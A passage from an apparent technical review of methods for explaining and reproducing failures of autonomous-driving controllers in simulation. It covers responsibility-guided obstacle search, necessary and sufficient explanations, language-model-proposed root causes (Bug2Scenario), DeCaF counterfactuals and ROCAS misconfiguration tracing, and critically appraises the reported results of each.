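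Distinguishing crashes by the obstacle the car hits solves the problem of Suzy and Billy simply. Suppose the car hits obstacle 2, but would have hit obstacle 4 if obstacle 2 had not been there. Because O records whether the car hits obstacle 2 again, obstacle 4 alone is not a sufficient explanation. If O recorded only whether the car crashed, obstacle 4 alone could count as one, even though the car never touched obstacle 4. The type of failure serves the same purpose as Halpern's variables for whose stone hit the bottle.

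### Trying every combination

The simplest way to find a sufficient explanation is to simulate every combination of observed obstacles and keep the smallest one that reproduces the crash. Each additional obstacle doubles the number of simulations, so six obstacles need 64 (2⁶) and 15 need 32,768.

Software engineers reduce failing tests with a method called delta debugging, which takes less computation. In the version that *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* describes, the algorithm cuts the test into two parts and runs each one. If one part still fails, the algorithm continues with that part. If neither fails, it cuts the test into smaller pieces, runs each piece, and also tries leaving out one piece at a time. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear.

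Researchers call the failing test that delta debugging produces 1-minimal. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) point out in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* that it is not necessarily the smallest possible failing test. They work with an elevator company whose tests can cover a full day of traffic with thousands of passengers. Delta debugging can reduce such a test to the relatively few events just before a bad dispatching decision.

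A 1-minimal set is not always a sufficient explanation. Suppose obstacles 2, 4 and 7 together reproduce a crash and no two of them do, but obstacle 7 does so alone. The set of three is 1-minimal because removing any one obstacle prevents the crash, but it is not a sufficient explanation because obstacle 7 is enough. This can happen because an obstacle may divert the car away from a crash as well as towards one. Confirming that a set of ten obstacles is 1-minimal takes only ten runs, while testing every selection takes 1,024. Elimelech and colleagues did not compare their methods with delta debugging, although it would have been a natural comparison.

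### Using responsibility to guide the search

Elimelech and colleagues instead try to reduce the number of runs by starting with the obstacles that seem to matter most. They rank obstacles by degree of responsibility, a measure from Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*. Chockler and Halpern observe that each voter in an 11–0 election victory seems less responsible for the result than each winning voter in a 6–5 victory. They define the degree of responsibility as

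1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one. At 6–5, every winning vote already decides the election, so N is 0 and each winning voter's responsibility is 1. At 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides first, which gives each voter 1/6. Suzy's responsibility for the broken bottle is 1/2, because one thing has to change (Billy's throw) before the result depends on hers. Billy's is 0, because his throw was not a cause.

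For a crash, an obstacle's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. In the earlier example, removing obstacle 6 is enough to prevent the car from hitting it, so obstacle 6 scores 1. Obstacles 1 and 3 score 1/2 each because both must be removed to prevent the crash. An obstacle that belongs to no necessary explanation scores 0.

Computing these scores exactly would take too many runs, so the guided search estimates them:

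1. It removes random selections of observed obstacles, runs each altered scene, and records the selections that changed the outcome.
2. It discards any recorded selection that contains a smaller recorded one.
3. It gives each obstacle 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining selection that includes it.

For example, suppose the crash stops when the search removes obstacle 2, obstacles 2 and 4, or obstacles 1 and 3. The search discards the selection of 2 and 4, because removing 2 alone is enough. Obstacle 2 scores 1, obstacles 1 and 3 each score 1/2, and obstacle 4 scores 0.

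The search then starts with the highest-scoring obstacle and adds the others in order until the same crash recurs. The resulting list reproduces the crash but may include unnecessary obstacles. An optional last step, called minimisation, tests subsets of the list to find the smallest one that still reproduces the crash.

The scores measure whether removing an obstacle would stop the crash, while the search looks for obstacles that are enough to reproduce it. Yaacov and colleagues say the reason for this mismatch is mostly practical. Crashes are rare among the random reruns, so the reruns provide much more information about what stops a crash than about what reproduces one.

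### How many runs the search saves

Elimelech and colleagues tested both searches on 32 crashes of a neural controller in LiteRacer, a small open-source driving simulator. The track had the same shape in every scene, and eight scenes each had 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. They found the crashes with a method from *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), which treats the search for a failing scene as a path-planning problem. The table shows the median number of simulation runs, which for the guided search includes minimisation and the 100, 200 or 300 random samples used for the ranking.

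| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

With six obstacles, the ranking alone took more runs than trying every combination, but with 15 obstacles and 200 samples, guidance cut the number of runs by about two thirds. The guided search with minimisation always found an explanation as small as the exhaustive search's. The median explanation contained two obstacles in the simplest scenes and three in the most complex.

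Without minimisation, the guided search with 100 samples took 105 to 109 runs, almost regardless of the number of obstacles. But its explanations for the 15-obstacle scenes had a median size of 9.5, which is too large to help an engineer much.

Ranking the obstacles from too few samples can increase the total number of runs. With 15 obstacles and 100 samples, the guided search took more runs than the exhaustive one. A poor ranking puts irrelevant obstacles ahead of relevant ones, so the list is longer by the time the crash recurs. Minimisation then tests selections from that list, and each extra obstacle doubles the work. With 200 samples, the median length of the list fell from 9.5 to 7.5. Using 300 samples shortened it only slightly more, which did not make up for the extra sampling.

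The exhaustive search is a weak baseline, however, because it keeps testing combinations even after it has found a small one that works. The number of runs it needs depends on how many obstacles the car observed before crashing. The median of 1,152 runs is halfway between 2⁸ and 2¹¹, so the two middle scenes must have had 8 and 11 observed obstacles. A search that tried the smallest selections first and stopped at the first success would also find a smallest explanation. For 11 observed obstacles and an explanation of three, it would need at most 1 + 11 + 55 + 165 = 232 runs, well below the guided search's 399. The guided search may still need fewer runs in scenes with more observed obstacles or larger explanations, but these 32 crashes do not establish that.

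### Measuring how far an obstacle has to move

Because an obstacle is either present or absent in this model, many obstacles can get the same responsibility score. In October 2026, Yaacov and colleagues described a crash for which obstacles 7, 8 and 9 together were the only sufficient explanation. Removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 stopped the crash, so all five scored 1. Someone using the ranking would have had no reason to try obstacles 7, 8 and 9 before 0 and 5.

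Yaacov and colleagues break such ties by moving obstacles instead of removing them. An obstacle that only has to shift slightly to prevent the crash probably matters more than one that has to move a long way. They define distance-weighted responsibility as

1 / (1 + d)

where d is the distance between the original scene and the closest altered scene that moves this obstacle and ends differently. If other obstacles have to move as well, their movement adds to the distance. The altered scene also has to be minimal, which means that a smaller change to only some of the same obstacles would not have been enough.

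To estimate these scores, the algorithm shifts random selections of obstacles by random amounts, runs the altered scenes, and considers those closest to the original first. With 200 samples, it gave these results for the five tied obstacles:

| Obstacle | Score when removed | Distance-weighted score | Implied distance d | In the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 | yes |
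| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 | no |

The implied distances follow from the formula. For obstacle 8, 1 / (1 + 0.11) is about 0.90. The three obstacles in the explanation now come first, so the search would find the explanation without adding the other two obstacles.

The scores depend on how the analyst measures distance. The example uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance, with each obstacle's coordinates scaled from 0 to 1 both across and along the track. Moving an obstacle by a tenth of the track's width therefore counts as much as moving it by a tenth of the track's length, which may be many times farther. Yaacov and colleagues also tried Chamfer distance, which compares each obstacle with the nearest one in the other scene, so two obstacles swapping places counts as no change. Users can choose a distance that better suits their system.

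### Results on two simulators

Yaacov and colleagues compared the old and new rankings on 12 kinds of track in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, a more detailed driving simulator. For each kind of track, they used 100 crashes in which there were 10 to 14 obstacles and the car had observed all of them. The new ranking consistently led to an explanation in fewer runs than the old one, often by a wide margin. Increasing the number of samples from 50 to 100 usually reduced the number of runs further.

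They also tested each ranking on crashes with several explanations. They found every explanation for a crash, then added obstacles in ranked order and recorded what fraction of the explanations was complete at each point. The area under this curve is larger when the obstacles that matter come early. The area cannot reach 1, because an explanation made up of three obstacles is never complete before its third obstacle is added.

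With Euclidean distance, the new ranking did better in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles and tied in the other. The area, averaged over the reported results, rose from 0.16 to 0.33 in LiteRacer and from 0.25 to 0.37 in MetaDrive. With Chamfer distance, the new ranking also did better in 74 combinations and was behind by 0.01 in the other.

In a scene with 12 obstacles, three of which form the only explanation, a perfect ranking scores about 0.75 and a random order averages about 0.2. If explanations in LiteRacer were typically about that size, as they were in the earlier experiments, the old ranking was no better than chance. The new ranking is clearly better but still puts many irrelevant obstacles near the top.

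### Making more failing tests from one crash

An engineer who has found one crash may want more examples of it, to study the problem or to check that a repair works. The engineer can use a sufficient explanation to create them. In the example where the car hits obstacle 6, the engineer keeps obstacles 3, 5 and 6 in place, moves or replaces the others, and runs each new scene. Yaacov and colleagues call this failure amplification in their paper on sufficient and necessary explanations. It should produce the same kind of crash much more often than random placement would, because it keeps the obstacles known to be able to cause it.

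The engineer still has to run the new scenes, because "sufficient" only means that the obstacles cause the crash on an otherwise empty track. In the crash with five tied obstacles, for example, obstacles 7, 8 and 9 reproduce the crash on their own. But if the engineer restores all the other obstacles except obstacle 0, the crash does not recur, even though 7, 8 and 9 are still in place. The restored obstacles must change the car's path enough to avoid it.

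Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is simplified. A more general version would require an explanation to hold across a range of surroundings, not just on an empty track. Such explanations would be more useful for creating tests, but checking each candidate would take many more runs. None of these experiments measured how often scenes built around a sufficient explanation fail again.

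### Letting a language model propose the cause

Removing obstacles one by one works on a small test track, but a realistic driving scene also has moving traffic, routes, signals and weather. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest which parts of such a scene matter to a failure. It starts with a failure already found by DriveFuzz, a fuzzer that repeatedly alters and runs driving scenarios to look for failures. The tests run Autoware, an open-source driving system, in the CARLA simulator.

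The method has four steps:

1. The language model receives the scenario, the type of violation and a summary of the recording around the failure. It proposes a root-cause pattern, which lists the objects involved, how they interacted, what went wrong, and what later tests must keep the same.
2. The model suggests variations that preserve this pattern, such as different weather or a different position for another vehicle.
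3. A program with fixed rules turns each suggestion into exact coordinates and settings, and rejects those that are not feasible.
4. The simulator runs the new scenario, and human reviewers decide whether it failed for the same reason.

The human review is necessary because the same violation can have different causes and because a variant can produce an unrelated failure. In one case, Autoware collided with another road user whose route crossed its own. When a language model received only a summary of the scenario and the label "collision", its variant produced a red-light violation instead. The variant based on the root-cause pattern kept the original conflict between the two routes.

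Cao and colleagues chose 30 failures and had each of six language models create one variant of every failure, giving 180 variants. For comparison, the same models created another 180 from only the scenario summary and the violation label. Two doctoral students helped review the results.

| Result | With the root-cause pattern | With the label only |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 94 | 87 |
| Original cause clearly preserved | 65 | 53 |
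| Original cause clearly or partly preserved | 99 | 80 |

The pattern increased the share of variants that clearly preserved the cause from 29% to 36%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.104). When partly preserved cases are included, the share rose from 44% to 55%, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.011). At least five of these 99 variants had no recorded violation, so the broader measure includes some near misses as well as failures.

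Even the significant result is less certain than it looks. The statistical test treats the 180 pairs of variants as independent, but each original failure appears six times, once for each language model. Some failures were much easier to reproduce than others. With the pattern, 62.5% of variants clearly preserved the cause when the original run had one type of violation, compared with 25% for two types and 5.6% for three. The six results for the same failure will therefore tend to agree, so the study has less information than 180 independent pairs would provide.

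For nine of the 30 failures, none of the six models produced a variant in the first round that clearly preserved the cause. Cao and colleagues gave one of the models the results of these attempts and let it try again for up to four more rounds. It succeeded with three of the nine failures, all by the third round. Only three of the 132 variants it produced in these additional rounds clearly preserved the cause.

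The proposed cause remains uncertain. Reviewers compared each variant with a pattern that a language model had helped to write, so a variant could match the pattern even if the pattern was wrong. Judging variants this way also favors the method, because only its variants came from prompts that included the pattern. A stronger test would remove the supposed cause from the original scenario, for example by moving the other vehicle off the conflicting route, and check whether Autoware then drives safely.

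## What must change to avoid a failure

An engineer who can reproduce a crash may still not know how to prevent it. In the earlier example, the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause this crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 1 or only obstacle 3 from the original scene does not prevent the crash. Removing both does, although those two obstacles cannot cause it by themselves.

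Yaacov and colleagues use this example to distinguish two aims of failure analysis. To reproduce the crash, the analyst starts with an empty track and asks which obstacles bring the crash back, whereas to avoid it, the analyst starts with the full scene and asks which obstacles must be removed.

### Necessary explanations

A necessary explanation is a set of scene elements that meets two conditions:

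- Removing the whole set from the original scene stops the failure.
- Removing only part of the set does not.

Obstacles 1 and 3 meet both conditions. Obstacle 6 alone also meets them, because the car cannot hit it once it is removed, but the engineer learns nothing new from this.

Removing elements one at a time can miss a necessary explanation. *LMM-enhanced Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2024) describes LEADE, a tool that replays safety violations by the Apollo driving system and removes one road user at a time. If the violation still occurs, LEADE classifies that road user as not essential. In the example, this check would classify both obstacle 1 and obstacle 3 as not essential.

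Yaacov and colleagues search for necessary explanations much as they do for sufficient ones, but they remove obstacles from the full scene instead of adding them to an empty track:

1. Run the failing scene and list the obstacles that the car observed and that the analyst is allowed to change.
2. Rank these obstacles by degree of responsibility, estimated from random removals as before.
3. Remove the highest-ranked obstacle from the original scene, then the next one as well, and continue until the outcome changes.
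4. Test smaller selections of the removed obstacles and keep the smallest one that still changes the outcome.

A poor ranking makes the search longer but doesn't make its answer wrong, because in the worst case step 3 removes every obstacle. This assumes the crash stops once they are all gone, which is reasonable if the car can drive the empty track, but less so if the analyst has to leave some obstacles in place. For example, if obstacle 6 has to stay and the car would hit it even with nothing else on the track, removing all the others will not stop the crash. The search may then end without an answer, even if removing only some of the others would have worked.

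### What a full list of sufficient explanations reveals

Yaacov and colleagues say that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other, which is true of a single explanation. But an engineer who knew every sufficient explanation could work out how to stop the crash, by removing at least one obstacle from each. If the remaining obstacles still caused the crash, the smallest group of them that did so would be a sufficient explanation with none of its obstacles removed, which is impossible because the engineer has removed at least one from every sufficient explanation.

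Suppose the two sufficient explanations in the example are the only ones. Obstacle 5 belongs to both, so removing it alone should stop the crash. The minimal sets that intersect both explanations are obstacle 5 alone, obstacle 6 alone, and obstacles 1 and 3 together.

Removing any one of these sets is guaranteed to prevent the crash, but other removals might work too. To rule that out, the engineer must assume that adding obstacles never prevents a failure. Then, if all the obstacles in a sufficient explanation remain, the crash will still happen, whatever else is on the track. Every successful removal must therefore include at least one obstacle from every sufficient explanation, and the necessary explanations are exactly the minimal sets that do so.

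*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves a very similar result for classifiers. The minimal sets of input values that guarantee a prediction and the minimal sets that must change to allow a different one determine each other in the same way. This result needs no extra assumption, because a guarantee has to hold whatever the other inputs are, while a sufficient explanation of a crash only has to work on an empty track. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) adds that it is often more efficient to start by finding the sets that must change and then calculate the others from them.

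A car that reacts to its surroundings can violate the assumption. Suppose obstacle A makes the car swerve right and hit obstacle B. If the engineer adds obstacle C just before A, the car may pass A on the other side and miss B. Adding obstacle D may then make the car return to its original path and hit B again. In the scene with all four obstacles, A and B are a sufficient explanation. But removing D alone also stops the crash, even though D is not part of that explanation.

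The crash with five tied obstacles, from Yaacov and colleagues' work on moving obstacles, fits this pattern. Obstacles 7, 8 and 9 together form the only sufficient explanation, so under the assumption, only removals that include at least one of them should prevent the crash. An engineer who relied on this assumption would miss obstacles 0 and 5, although removing either one also prevents the crash.

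Delta debugging, the standard method for shrinking a failing test, makes the same assumption. Tao and Xue (2025), in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment*, point out that it does not always hold even for ordinary programs. Their method uses earlier runs to estimate how far to trust the assumption, then decides which tests to skip based on that estimate. The method cut processing time by 59% compared with one existing tool and by 22% compared with another.

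Valle and colleagues shortened failing tests for systems whose behaviour varies from run to run, including elevators, a small rover and a robot arm. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the full tests did, apparently because some of the deleted parts had been making the failure less likely. On two of the rover's three circuits, the typical shortened test reproduced the failure every time.

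### How many runs the search takes

Yaacov and colleagues tested their search on 12 kinds of track in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive. Each kind had 100 failing scenes, 20 for each number of obstacles from 15 to 19. The car had observed every obstacle. The one it hit had to stay in place, which ruled out the trivial explanation that the car crashed because that obstacle was there. The search used 50 random samples to rank the obstacles.

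For comparison, an exhaustive search tried single obstacles first, then pairs, then larger sets, and stopped at the first success. This is a fairer baseline than the one in the earlier work on sufficient explanations, which kept searching after finding an answer. The table shows the number of simulation runs for some of the tracks.

| Track | 15 obstacles, exhaustive | 15 obstacles, guided | 19 obstacles, exhaustive | 19 obstacles, guided |
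|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, lane shifts, long and wide | 161 | 52 | 402 | 161 |
| LiteRacer, sine curve, short and narrow | 442 | 161 | 2,816 | 2,076 |
| LiteRacer, segmented, short and narrow | 737 | 501 | 3,169 | 2,305 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 437 | 343 | 340 | 324 |
| MetaDrive, straight | 761 | 573 | 972 | 836 |
| MetaDrive, mixed | 284 | 255 | 799 | 713 |

The guided search needs fewer runs in all 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. It saves 22% to 78% of runs in LiteRacer but only 5% to 28% in MetaDrive. Narrow tracks took the most runs. With 18 removable obstacles, trying every set of up to three takes 987 runs, so a figure of 3,169 runs means that some crashes persisted until the search removed at least four obstacles.

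The run counts for the guided search may leave out the 50 sampling runs. Yaacov and colleagues say the counts include all runs, but the lowest count, 52, would then leave only two runs for the rest of the search. They also say that in some MetaDrive settings the ranking did not save enough runs to offset the sampling, which fits the table only if the 50 runs are added to the counts. The two smallest savings, 16 and 29 runs, would then become increases.

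### DeCaF searches for a passing test

Another way to study how to avoid a failure is to look for a counterfactual, a passing test that differs as little as possible from the failing one. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) presents DeCaF, a tool that does this for models in Simulink, a program engineers use to simulate control systems. The inputs are signals that vary over time, such as a driver's use of the throttle and brake. DeCaF represents each signal by a few values at regular intervals, called control points.

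DeCaF works in four stages:

1. **Collecting tests.** A search algorithm repeatedly alters the input signals to find tests that violate a requirement, or come as close as possible. DeCaF labels the resulting tests as passes or failures.
2. **Learning a model.** A machine-learning model learns to predict the label from the control points. Ghazal and colleagues call this a causal model, but it learns only which inputs tend to accompany passes and failures.
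3. **Finding counterfactuals.** For each failing test, DeCaF looks for similar inputs that should pass. It can alter the test at random, use a genetic algorithm, or pick the most similar passing tests from its collection. It then runs each candidate in the simulator, so a wrong prediction by the model wastes a run but cannot turn a failure into a pass.
4. **Writing an assertion.** A rule learner turns the counterfactuals for one failure, at most seven, into a condition on the inputs.

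In one example, an automatic gearbox fails a test when the engine exceeds its limit of 4,750 revolutions per minute within the first ten seconds. DeCaF finds a passing test and produces an assertion that the throttle must stay at or below 54.5 for about the first 7 seconds and at or below 59.3 from about 36 to 42 seconds, and that the brake must be at least 212.3 from about 17 to 33 seconds.

If the requirement covers only the first ten seconds, as the example suggests, only the first part can affect the result, because braking at 17 seconds cannot lower the engine speed at 10 seconds. A counterfactual can therefore include changes that did nothing to prevent the failure, and the assertion may then list them as conditions for passing.

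### What DeCaF achieved on its own test systems

Ghazal and colleagues tested DeCaF on the gearbox, an adaptive cruise control and a line of five cars following each other. It collected 670 tests, of which 402 failed. The most successful version learned its model with M5, a decision tree with a regression formula at each leaf, and picked similar passing tests from the collection. It found a working counterfactual for 93% of failures in both the gearbox and the cruise control and 59% in the line of cars, an average of 82%. With the same kind of model, random alterations averaged 55%.

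The researchers also checked whether the changes were necessary by restoring one input signal at a time to its original values and rerunning the test to see whether the failure returned. The best version scored 0.55 out of 1 on average, and only 0.13 for the line of cars, so many of its changes were unnecessary. This is a natural result of picking an existing test, which may differ from the failing one at every control point, as the counterfactuals for the gearbox and the cruise control did.

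The assertions were short, with fewer than two conditions on average, but they did not reliably prevent failures. Ghazal and colleagues generated 50 new inputs for each failure by varying the changed control points within the assertion's limits. On average, 71% of these inputs passed for the best version, and only 57% passed for the cruise control. Such assertions are therefore better used to suggest further tests than to define a safe operating range.

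### Comparing three ways to find a counterfactual

Yaacov and colleagues compared DeCaF, random search, and their own method, which is based on necessary explanations. They gave each method the same number of simulation runs. Their method uses a third of its runs to find these explanations. In each remaining run, it picks one explanation and moves only the obstacles in it. Random search alters the failing scene at random and keeps the closest scene that avoids the original failure.

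With 400 runs in LiteRacer, necessary explanations and random search succeeded in every scene, while DeCaF sometimes failed. MetaDrive was harder. The table shows MetaDrive success rates with 100 runs and average distances from the original scene with 400 runs.

| Measure | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on MetaDrive curve | 87% | 59% | 74% |
| Success on MetaDrive straight | 74% | 27% | 38% |
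| Success on MetaDrive mixed | 80% | 54% | 60% |
| Distance in LiteRacer | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Distance in MetaDrive | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

Necessary explanations led to the closest counterfactuals in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles. The distances cover only scenes where all three methods succeeded, so they leave out many of the hardest scenes. DeCaF's distances were about as good with fewer runs. DeCaF was also slower. For example, on the short, narrow sine-curve track with 15 obstacles, it took 18 minutes, while the others took 11 minutes each.

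These results favor necessary explanations for scenes made up of separate obstacles, but they are weaker evidence about DeCaF in general. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced the rival method, and it applied DeCaF to obstacle positions rather than the time-varying signals DeCaF was designed for. It also gave DeCaF far fewer simulations. In its original evaluation, DeCaF could use up to 300 simulations for each of 30 or 50 training tests, a maximum of 9,000 or 15,000 per requirement, compared with 100 to 400 here. However, DeCaF kept only one test from each search, so the smaller budget may have hurt its results less than one would expect from these numbers.

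### An avoided failure may not be a safe outcome

Under the definition of a necessary explanation, a removal counts as successful if the car no longer fails in the same way, even if it doesn't reach the end of the track. In the example from Elimelech and colleagues where the car hits a different obstacle after the analyst removes one, the removed obstacle is a necessary explanation of the first crash.

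This definition makes sense for explaining a crash, because the removed obstacle did contribute to it, but it is too weak for an engineer who wants the car to drive safely. The search could use a stricter test that accepts a removal only if the car completes its task. It might then have to remove more obstacles, but it would need no additional information from the simulator.

The same problem affects the comparison with DeCaF. Yaacov and colleagues describe a counterfactual as a scene in which the system passes, but they measure success by whether it avoids the original failure, so some of the successes may be different crashes. If so, the measure could favor the two methods designed only to avoid the original failure over DeCaF, which looks for tests that pass.

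Even when the passing scene most similar to a crash is a real pass, it is likely to be a near miss, because a scene with more room to spare would usually differ more from the original. An engineer who wants a safety margin has to specify one, for example by requiring the car to stay at least a metre from every obstacle.

### Why moving an obstacle seldom repairs anything

Suppose the engineer removes obstacles 1 and 3 and the simulated car reaches the end of the track. The controller hasn't changed, so it will crash again in the original scene. Shaw and colleagues use "repair" for a change to the faulty code, after which the original failing test should pass. The engineer has learned something about the crash, but removing the obstacles is not a repair by that definition.

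The diagnosis still helps with the repair because it suggests that the engineer should study how the controller reacts to obstacles 1 and 3, and perhaps retrain it on scenes with similar arrangements. The engineer then has to rerun the original scene with both obstacles back in place. Shaw and colleagues warn that an automatic repair can become too specialised to the tests that guided it and cause new faults elsewhere, so one successful rerun isn't enough. The engineer can also vary the positions of obstacles 1 and 3 and test the new controller on unrelated scenes.

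Changing a system's surroundings can remedy a failure when someone controls those surroundings. If a box blocks a warehouse robot, a worker can move the box so the robot can finish its task. A car manufacturer cannot control where other cars are parked on a public road, but it can change the system's own settings, such as its maximum speed, and sell the car with the new values.

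## Tracing failures to settings and modules

A misconfiguration is a setting whose value causes or permits a failure. Driving and robot software has many settings that could be misconfigured. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) counted 1,114 settings in Apollo. *CARE* (Hossen, Kharade and colleagues, 2023) mentions 622 for ArduCopter, a program that flies drones, and more than 220 for the navigation software of the Robot Operating System (ROS), a framework that many robots use.

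The effect of one setting can also depend on another. Suppose a robot's sensor reports obstacles once a second and the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second. Its map can be a second out of date, so the robot may stop half a metre from its target. At a tenth of the speed, the same sensor rate would cause an error of only 5 centimetres. Whether a value works can also depend on the robot's surroundings. The inflation radius, a setting in ROS, keeps the robot a certain distance from obstacles. A radius that works in a wide corridor can leave the robot stuck where two obstacles stand close together.

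Garcia and colleagues (2020) sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware into 13 root causes and attributed 27.25% of them to incorrect configuration. That category also covers files for building and installing the software, so the share due to driving settings is smaller. Seegers and colleagues drew on this work for their haulage trucks and also cite a study of 221 bugs in seven ROS systems. Those failures often spread across several components even when the fix belonged in a single file, which makes it hard to trace a symptom to the setting or module at fault.

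### ROCAS changes the scene first, then the settings

In one of the accidents that Feng and colleagues studied, Apollo approaches an intersection where another car is creeping along at 0.98 metres per second. Apollo treats the car as a stationary object and hits it. ROCAS analyses the accident in four steps:

1. **Replay the accident.** Apollo's log contains its own position and the positions of nearby vehicles. ROCAS converts these into the simulator's coordinates and replays the last 30 seconds.
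2. **Change the scene.** ROCAS leaves Apollo's settings alone and looks for a small change to the surroundings that prevents the accident. Here it is enough to raise the other car's speed to 1.2 metres per second.
3. **Compare the two runs.** ROCAS compares the messages that Apollo's modules exchanged in the crash with those in the safe run. The first relevant difference appears in the prediction module.
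4. **Change that module's settings.** ROCAS restores the original scene and varies only the prediction module's settings. The accident disappears when it lowers the speed below which an obstacle counts as stationary, from 0.99 to 0.50 metres per second.

The other car had been moving just slowly enough to fall below the threshold.

The safe run in step 2 is a counterfactual scene, used here mainly as a reference for step 3. A genetic algorithm searches for it by changing things such as the position, speed and colour of vehicles, the traffic lights and the weather. The search favours changes to objects close to and in front of the car, favours scenes where all road users follow paths similar to their original ones, and penalises large or numerous changes. Without the preference for similar paths, it could prevent almost any collision by stopping all the traffic.

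ROCAS compares two messages field by field. A field scores 0 if it is identical in both messages and 1 if it differs. If a field contains a list, its score is the average over the list's entries. Suppose two planning messages each contain a lane number and four points of the planned path. If the lane is the same and one of the four points differs, the fields score 0 and 0.25, and the difference between the messages is the average of these scores, 0.125.

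Messages differ between any two runs, even before anything goes wrong, so ROCAS looks for sudden jumps in the difference. In the accident with the slow car, the difference jumped after 4.5 seconds for prediction messages, after 7.0 for planning messages and after 7.1, at the moment of the crash, for control messages. ROCAS starts from the control module and works backwards, adding a module to the chain if its jump came no more than three seconds before the next module's. It then picks the earliest module in the chain.

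This step looks fragile. The prediction messages differed by about 28.9% before the jump and 30.7% after it, a small change relative to the noise. The result also depends heavily on the three-second limit, which Feng and colleagues chose because it is a common human reaction time. Prediction jumped 2.5 seconds before planning, so with a two-second limit ROCAS would not have linked the two jumps and would have searched the planning settings instead.

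In the last step, ROCAS accepts new settings only if the car behaves almost as before until shortly before the accident. This rules out fixes such as setting the maximum speed to zero, which would avoid every accident.

### What ROCAS found in 144 accidents

Feng and colleagues collected 184 simulated accidents and other failures from six earlier studies. They dropped failures that only made the car inefficient, such as taking a longer route, and failures that nobody could trigger from outside. This left 144 collisions and sudden stops, which they sorted into 12 types. Seven types involved Apollo and five involved LAV, an open-source system that won a 2021 driving competition in the CARLA simulator. The table shows six of the types.

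| Accident | Scene change that prevented it | Module | Setting change that prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo hits a slow car | Other car's speed, 0.98 to 1.2 m/s | Prediction | Speed limit for "stationary", 0.99 to 0.50 |
| Apollo stops although it could pass between two stopped vehicles | One vehicle moved by about 5 cm | Planning | Sideways buffer, 0.60 to 0.20 |
| Apollo hits a car that is turning left | Other car's speed, 6 to 4 m/s | Planning | Yield distance, 5 to 2 |
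| Apollo hits a truck that is skidding | Truck's angle, 310° to 300° | Planning | Overlap buffer, 0.1 to 1.0 |
| LAV stops in a roundabout because of a red truck | Truck removed | Perception | Braking threshold, 0.10 to 0.20 |
| LAV stops for a traffic light meant for another road | Light changed to green | Perception | Braking threshold, 0.10 to 0.90 |

ROCAS found the misconfiguration for 10 of the 12 types. In one of the other two, vehicles hit a stationary Apollo car from the side or from behind. In the other, LAV had no possible route to its destination and drove off the road. No setting would have helped in either case, because the software had no feature to handle these situations. An empty result was therefore reasonable, but an engineer could not distinguish it from a failed search.

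Three types account for 116 of the 144 accidents, so the evidence is less varied than one might expect from the total. The results are also reported by type, so it is unclear how consistently ROCAS succeeds across accidents of the same type.

Searching the settings took 76.3% of the running time, changing the scene took 16.4%, and comparing the runs took 7.3%. When Feng and colleagues searched all modules' settings instead of one module's, they found no misconfiguration within 12 hours. This broader search was their only baseline because they knew of no existing tool for the task. The comparison shows that narrowing the search helps, but it doesn't test whether ROCAS narrows it better than another method would.

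ROCAS excludes a reported average of 85.8% of Apollo's settings. That figure is an unweighted average over four modules, including the control module, which has only 55 settings and caused none of the 12 accident types. Most of the Apollo accidents came from the planning module, which has 222 settings, so in practice the reduction was closer to 80%.

### A setting can prevent an accident without being at fault

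Apollo uses the yield distance in the table to decide where to stop when it gives way to another vehicle. The car crashed when this distance was set to 10, but not when it was set to 2. With a large value, the planned stopping point was so close to Apollo that it could not stop in time, so the planner dropped the plan to yield and the car drove on. The setting's name is misleading because it might lead an engineer to expect a larger distance to be safer.

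In the truck accident, ROCAS prevented the collision by widening Apollo's safety buffer from 0.1 to 1.0, but the underlying fault was in the code. Apollo draws a box around each vehicle and checks whether the box will overlap with Apollo's own path. Feng and colleagues read the code and found that it treated the truck as pointing in its direction of travel. The truck was skidding on a wet road, so it pointed in a different direction and stuck out beyond the box. Once they made the code use the truck's true angle, Apollo stopped in time with the old buffer.

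The wider buffer hides this bug and might make Apollo stop for vehicles that are not in its way. The scene change gave a better clue to the bug, because turning the truck by 10 degrees also prevented the crash. ROCAS users should therefore look at both results and read the code that uses the setting before changing its value.

Raising LAV's braking threshold to 0.90 is more worrying. LAV's camera model estimates the probability that the car needs to brake, and LAV brakes if the estimate exceeds the threshold. At 0.90, an estimate of 80% for a real red light would no longer make LAV brake. Feng and colleagues ran regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something else. In 200 tests, every new configuration completed more missions than the original. But they made these tests by slightly altering the accident scenes, where the new settings had an advantage, so the tests provide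 little evidence about how LAV would perform at ordinary junctions.

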